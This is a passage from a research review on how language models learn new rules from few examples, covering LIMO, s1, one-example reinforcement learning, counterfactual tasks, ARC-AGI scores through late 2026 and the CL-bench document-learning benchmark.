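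When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model continued the pattern and gave every new pair the same label, regardless of its numbers. In the fine-tuned network, the activity for different pairs collapsed into two groups, one for each label. With the examples in the prompt, the network kept much more detail about each pair. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that discarding this detail may explain why fine-tuning on few examples sometimes generalises worse. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with the celebrity results, where answering the questions meant rearranging information from the training sentences.

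So prompting will work better when the task suits the way a model generalises from examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning when there are many new cases of exactly the kind the model was trained on. Neither study covers the strongest recent models.

### Teaching long reasoning with few solutions

The most surprising results from fine-tuning on very little data came in mathematics. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with long written-out solutions. The table compares the resulting model with two copies of the same base model that they fine-tuned on much larger datasets. MATH500 comes from the MATH problems, AIME24 is the 2024 AIME competition, and CHMath is a 2024 Chinese contest. LIMO's training data contained no Chinese problems.

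| Training data | AIME24 | MATH500 | CHMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5 | 59.2 | 11.2 |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2 | 80.6 | 74.1 |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1 | 94.8 | 75.4 |

"LIMO: Less Is More for Reasoning" concludes that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and that the 817 training examples showed it how to use this knowledge in long, careful reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same examples. This older model has the same design and size but saw less and poorer mathematical text in pretraining. It reached 10.0% on AIME24 and 60.4% on MATH500. The comparison supports the claim that the examples' effect depends on earlier knowledge, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

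The method relied on much more than 817 examples. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems, removed those that a smaller model could solve, and kept only those on which strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed. The solutions came from people and from such models, and the team reviewed them for clarity and for how often they included checks of their own steps. The choice of problems mattered, since a model trained on problems from past AIME contests scored about 16 points higher on AIME24 than one trained on the same number of easy problems. Each example could also run to thousands of tokens, so it carried far more information than a label like "positive". Some of the apparent learning from 817 examples is therefore the transfer of a way of working from models that had needed much more training.

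Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got similar results by training the same base model on 1,000 questions. Gemini wrote the first set of solutions, and a later version used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Muennighoff and colleagues also controlled how long the model reasoned, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue when it would otherwise have stopped. This raised its AIME24 score from 50% to 57% with no further training, so part of what these models can do depends on letting them reason for longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also presents s1, concludes that the ability to reason is "latent in pretrained weights".

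### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model, on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail. At each step the model wrote 1,024 answers to the problem, and training favoured the correct ones, as with DeepSeek-R1. The model could nearly solve the problem before training and had trouble only with the last step, calculating the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key gave 12.8.

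They also put the same problem in the prompt, so the two uses of one example can be compared directly. The averages cover six mathematics tests, including MATH500.

| Use of the example | 1.5B model: MATH500 | 1.5B model: average | 7B model: MATH500 | 7B model: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 | 51.0 | 22.4 |
| Four standard examples in the prompt | 49.8 | 18.0 | 59.2 | 21.7 |
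| The wind problem in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 | 75.4 | 37.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the wind problem | 72.8 | 35.0 | 79.2 | 40.2 |

Putting the problem in the prompt produced 84% of the average gain from training for the larger model and 45% for the smaller one. The smaller model averaged 35.9 after training on 1,209 problems, hardly more than after training on one.

Much of the gain came from formatting answers correctly. Before training, the small model put its final answer in the required box on only 60% of MATH500 questions, and the scoring software can only read answers in the box. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for any answer the software could read, right or wrong, its MATH500 score rose to 65.4%, about four-fifths of the full gain. Across the six tests, this format reward produced two-thirds of the gain. The rest seems to come from better reasoning, because scores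 on several tests kept rising after the model's formatting had stabilised.

The choice of problem mattered surprisingly little. Most of the problems tested raised the MATH500 score by about 28 points or more, and training on a geometry problem helped with algebra. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A wrong answer key did more harm when the model could learn to produce that answer. The MATH500 score was 57.0% with the key set to 4, compared with 64.4% when it was set to a number the model never guessed.

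One problem about sails cannot contain the methods for all these tests, so the training must mostly have brought out abilities the model already had. The instruction-tuned version of the same small model supports this, since it scored 73.4% on MATH500 without the extra training and only 74.6% with it. One example did less for a model that started with less mathematical ability. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3.2% to 43.6% with one problem and to 57.2% with 1,209. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues used the test results to choose the best point in training.

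A researcher can explain any success with little data after the fact by saying that the ability was "already present". This explanation becomes testable when it predicts failure, as it did for the older Qwen model. It also covers two different situations. The small model could often solve a problem and only had to present the answer properly. LIMO's model had the mathematical knowledge but seldom combined it into long solutions in which it checked its own work. Training on 817 such solutions may have taught it something new about how to work, even if it taught little new mathematics.

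## Learning rules the model has not met before

Examples or training often bring out something a model could already do, but this is least likely to explain a model's success when the rule is new. Researchers therefore test models on rules that are unlikely to appear in any training text. They alter familiar tasks, generate artificial ones, or pay people to invent puzzles, games and legal systems. Scores on some tests have risen very quickly. On the best-known one, GPT-3 scored 0%, and the leading models of November 2026 scored about 98%.

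### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

A model that adds correctly in base 10 might have a general method for adding, or one that works only for numbers as people usually write them. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing one assumption of a task while keeping the rest the same. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 35 + 26 is 62 instead of 61. They made "counterfactual" versions of 11 tasks, including Python programs that number lists from 1 and chess openings in which knights and bishops have swapped places. They also asked the models simple questions to check that they had interpreted the change correctly.

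Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar tasks with altered rules, such as addition in an unusual base. The models could do some of the altered tasks, but consistently did worse than on the originals. Giving them up to 16 worked examples of addition in an unusual base narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the gains levelled off. The researchers concluded that the models had some abstract skill but also relied on narrow procedures tied to the usual version of a task.

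Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy problem without any training on them. One kind used strings of letters: if "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "r s t" should become "r s u". Lewis and Mitchell (2024) replied by testing GPT models and people on similar problems with a shuffled alphabet, given in the prompt. If "b" and "u" swap places, for example, the letter after "t" is "b", so the answer is "r s b". People still did well on these problems, but the GPT models' scores fell sharply.

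Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered that the shuffled problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people. This is a reasonable defence of GPT-4's grasp of the rule, though the model still could not reliably apply the rule unaided. An altered task is often more laborious as well as less familiar, so a model may score low because it did not understand the rule or because it made a mistake while applying it.

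### Nine artificial tasks

Artificial tasks let the experimenter control both the rule and the data. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine such tasks, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each model. The inputs were mostly strings of symbols, mazes and lists of operations, so that the models could not rely on the meanings of words. Each prompt contained between 0 and 100 examples.

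The study sets a high bar for learning. A model has learned a task only if its error stays low on new inputs from any distribution, including ones unlike the examples:

P(error on new inputs ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the error the experimenter will tolerate and δ is the chance of exceeding it, both below one half. De Wynter adapts the standard definition from learning theory, in which the examples and the test inputs come from the same distribution. To test the stricter version, de Wynter made five test sets for each task, each further from the examples than the last. In the maze tasks, for instance, the size of the maze could change.

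The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The average column gives the models' mean score with whichever prompt and number of examples worked best for the task. It leaves out some models that ran out of tokens. The last column gives the score of the best of three simple classifiers, one of which copies the label of the most similar training items.

| Task | Best single model | Average of the models | Simple classifier |
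|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string of 0s and 1s have an even number of zeros? | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Does "abcabb" occur in a string? | 96 | 94 | 87 |
| Is the second half of a string the first half backwards? | 77 | 61 | 72 |
| Do these operations on a stack of symbols give this result? | 92 | 73 | 72 |
| Do these vending machine purchases leave this balance? | 94 | 81 | 84 |
| Does a path visit every point of a network once? | 93 | 89 | – |
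| Do these moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 83 | 77 | – |
| Do these moves lead out of a maze? | 70 | 63 | – |
| What balance do these vending machine purchases leave? | 20 | 16 | – |

The models clearly used the examples, since accuracy rose as more were given. On seven of the nine tasks, the best average came at 50 or 100 examples. De Wynter tried no more than 100, so accuracy on some of these tasks may peak at a higher number. When random words replaced the instructions, the models did badly with few examples but came close to their normal accuracy once they had enough. They must then have worked out the rule from the examples, which is task learning.

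But the learning was uneven. The models almost solved the search for "abcabb" but did poorly at checking a way out of a maze, although a very simple kind of machine can do both. They were worst at calculating the vending machine's balance, and extra examples made almost no difference. That task requires a series of correct sums, so the models may have failed at the arithmetic rather than at learning the rule.

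According to de Wynter, the simple classifiers beat the language models' average on half the tasks. But the table has classifier scores for only five tasks, and the classifiers beat the average on three of them. The classifiers also had the large advantage of training on 2,000 labelled items, while the language models saw at most 100. Even so, the best single model beat the classifier on four of the five tasks. This comparison is weak evidence that language models learn badly from examples.

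Accuracy fell slightly on average as the test inputs moved away from the examples. Chain-of-thought prompts gave the best average score on four tasks but were also the least robust, with accuracy falling more than three times as steeply as it did for prompts with only examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but a weak one that relies on regularities in the prompt.

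This conclusion applies to models from 2024 and earlier that answer in a single call. The study left out reasoning models because the experimenter cannot control their chain of thought. De Wynter expects them to do better on these tasks but to have the same kinds of weakness on harder ones.

### A puzzle with no instructions

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, is a collection of puzzles in which the solver must work out the task from examples alone. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then a new input grid for which the solver must produce the output. This invented puzzle is smaller than most real ones, whose grids have up to 30 rows and columns. Zero stands for an empty cell and each other number for a colour.

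```
Example 1
0 3 0        0 0 0
0 0 0   ->   0 0 0
0 0 0        0 3 0

Example 2
5 0 0        0 0 0
0 0 2   ->   0 0 0
0 0 0        5 0 2

Test
0 4 0
0 0 0   ->   ?
6 4 0
```

The first example fits several rules. The coloured cell may fall to the bottom, the whole grid may turn upside down, or every cell may move down two rows. The second example rules out the last two, because turning the grid upside down would leave the 2 in the middle row, and moving it two rows down would push it off the grid. In the test, the upper 4 falls and lands on the lower one:

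```
0 0 0
0 4 0
6 4 0
```

No example shows one cell landing on another, so the solver has to supply the idea that objects are solid. ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge like this, which everyone is assumed to have. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to another puzzle should not help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take on average about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from version 1 and about 300 seconds to solve one from version 2, which came out in 2025 and requires longer chains of reasoning.

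### From 0% to 98%

GPT-3 scored 0% on version 1 of ARC-AGI, and GPT-4o scored about 5% four years later, according to Chollet's post *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). For years, the best systems were specialised programs. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry scored 53.5% using test-time training. This is a form of fine-tuning in which a system adjusts its weights on the few examples of the puzzle it is about to solve, instead of learning from them in context.

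OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, changed this at the end of 2024. It scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles within a cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that enlarging models had done little to raise these scores and that the improvement came from reasoning before answering. It also says, without giving a figure, that even the newest base models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. By "base" it means models that answer without this extra reasoning, so the comparison is between answering with and without it, not between pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

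Version 2 remained difficult for a little longer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best version 2 score in the foundation's 2025 competition, where systems have to run offline on limited hardware, was 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 98.5% on version 1 and 92.5% to 95.8% on version 2 for the leading November 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from October, scored much lower, with 22.7% on version 1 and 1.9% on version 2.

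The offline systems have nearly caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams had passed 85% on the hidden puzzles of version 2 when the foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, which EconoTimes also reported in *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

### Training on similar puzzles

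The foundation believes that the models have practised on very similar puzzles, which would make these scores less meaningful. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the training data could cover the likely rules so thoroughly that every hidden puzzle resembles one the model has trained on. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC-AGI colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

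This shows that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material. But many web pages discuss the public puzzles, so it does not show that Google trained the model on millions of invented puzzles, or that such training produced its score. The evidence is clearer for some other systems. OpenAI told Chollet that it had trained the o3 he tested on 75% of the public training puzzles. The winners of the 2025 competition trained a model with 4 billion weights on artificial puzzles. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a public ranking for version 2. GPT-3 had over 2,000 times as many weights and scored 0% on the easier version. Much of the ability this test requires must therefore come from the right kind of training.

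Even after practice, a solver still has to find the rule that fits the examples, because the hidden puzzles have their own rules. Practice can provide the parts of a rule, such as falling, mirroring and counting, and the habit of combining them. Brown and colleagues described a range from recognising a task to learning a skill from scratch, and solving puzzles this way lies somewhere in the middle. People also bring familiar parts to these puzzles, but they do not need thousands of practice puzzles to begin.

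### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, also removes the examples. The model plays a simple game on a 64 by 64 grid, using a few keys and selecting cells. Nobody tells it the rules or how to win, so it has to act, watch what changes, work out the goal and then reach it. Each move gives it something like an example, consisting of a state, an action and the result, but the model must choose which examples to collect.

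The foundation hired developers to invent the games and tried to keep them unlike existing video games and unlike each other. One check was to write a single program that solves two games. If that program was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. The 110 hidden games also differ deliberately from the 25 public ones, which weakens the objection about practice but does not remove it.

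Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers finished each game. An average player does much worse. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level of a game that the model finishes:

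level score = (actions a typical successful person needed ÷ actions the model needed)²

If the person took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 50 gets 4%. The foundation limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more. A model that scores 60% may therefore have finished every game with some wasted moves, rather than failed 40% of them.

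At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The table shows how quickly this changed, using ARC Prize scores. The version 3 figures appear to be each model's best score across test set-ups.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
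| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solved nearly all of version 1 and almost nothing of version 3. Being able to infer a rule from examples someone else chose is evidently not enough to find one by experiment, though the set-up may explain some of the gap.

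### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The set-ups differ in what the model can remember between moves.

In the standard set-up, the model reasons privately before each move and the software then discards that reasoning, so only the notes in the model's reply carry over to the next move. The other set-up, which the foundation calls the provider adapter, uses the developer's own features to keep the private reasoning and to summarise a long history instead of cutting it off. The table shows Astra's scores in both set-ups at each reasoning setting.

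| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is at least 34 points at every level. Memory seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning. In the standard set-up, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to reason in its reply, which it can reread on the next move.

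OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move, and could no longer see its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes both kinds of score.

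The adapter is a better test of whether a model can learn a new rule, because the people who set the human baseline could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. It also contains nothing specific to these games, unlike the software that researchers built around the public games. That software raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The standard set-up is still useful as a narrower test of whether a model can write down what it has learned well enough to continue from its notes.

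The set-up cannot explain all the progress, because OpenAI's best score under standard conditions rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 in July to 62.7% with GPT-6 in September. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording details such as its position, what it carried and which way it faced.

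The December results show the same gap for other models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it. The set-up also changes the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 came first under standard conditions with 81.2%.

Tufa Labs won the offline competition on version 3 with a score of 72.56%. The entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the public ranking and comes closest to in-context learning as this field defines it. The system uses an open Qwen model and does not train on the test games. It tries short batches of moves to test its guesses, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any reusable programs to files it can read later. In one of the entries submitted for each version, Frieder had first used reinforcement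 learning on recordings of the system at work, so the ability to learn this way came partly from training.

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. It is also unknown how many similar games the model was trained on between March and September.

### New rules in long documents

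At work, people meet new rules in documents more often than in puzzles. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn from such documents. Specialists wrote 500 documents, which average about 10,000 tokens each with the task included. They include the laws and past cases of an invented country, the manual of a made-up programming language, and tables of experimental data. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks, and each document contains everything needed to solve its tasks. A model given the tasks without the documents solved under 1% of them, so prior knowledge alone was almost never enough.

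Ten reasoning models given the documents solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows the best three models and the weakest, with results for two of the four kinds of document.

| Model | All tasks | Applying a system of rules | Finding laws in data or simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
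| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of all ten | 17.2 | – | 11.8 |

Models did worst when they had to infer a rule from data instead of applying a stated one. They also did worse as the documents grew longer. More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Each task has an average of 16.6 requirements. Another model judges whether the answer meets each one, and the answer counts as correct only if it meets them all. A model that met each of 17 requirements with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, would pass about 17% of the tasks (0.9^17). Schaeffer and colleagues described the same effect for long answers scored by exact match. A model that scores 17% may therefore have learned most of what a document contains.

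Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, confirmed that many failures are near misses. In their tests, GPT-5.1 solved 22.55% of the tasks but met 76% of the individual requirements. It failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, and in three-quarters of these the missed requirement concerned how the answer had to be given, not what the answer was. In their example, a model asked to find anomalies in a log notices that one event number is missing but leaves out the exact warning label that the document prescribes for this case.

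Such requirements are easy to overlook because the question does not mention them, and only 23.3% could be inferred from it. The other source is the document, to which 95.5% could be traced, often to a remark in a section on another subject. This explains why 12 existing methods gained less than a point or made results worse. Several of them have the model check its own work or search the document for passages related to the question, and such a search will miss a rule about labels.

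Zhong and colleagues then tried a remedy with four steps:

1. The model reads the document and lists the requirements that any valid answer must meet. Examples from other tasks show it what such a list looks like.
2. It answers the question with the list in view.
3. It checks its answer against each item on the list.
4. It repairs whatever fails.

The lists covered 94.4% of the official requirements of this kind, which the model never saw. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 16.14% to 22.31%. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and smaller model, improved from 14.14% to 19.42%. When the researchers gave the model the list from a different task, its score fell below its starting score, so the gain came from the list's content, not from the additional checking.

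GPT-5.1 could thus find nearly all the local rules when asked to look for them, but it still failed more than 70% of the tasks even when given the list. It fails partly because it overlooks rules and partly because it makes mistakes when applying many of them at once. Neither study tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. These models learned the rules of unfamiliar games almost perfectly when they could keep their reasoning between moves, so GPT-5.1's scores are a poor guide to how they would handle an unfamiliar document.
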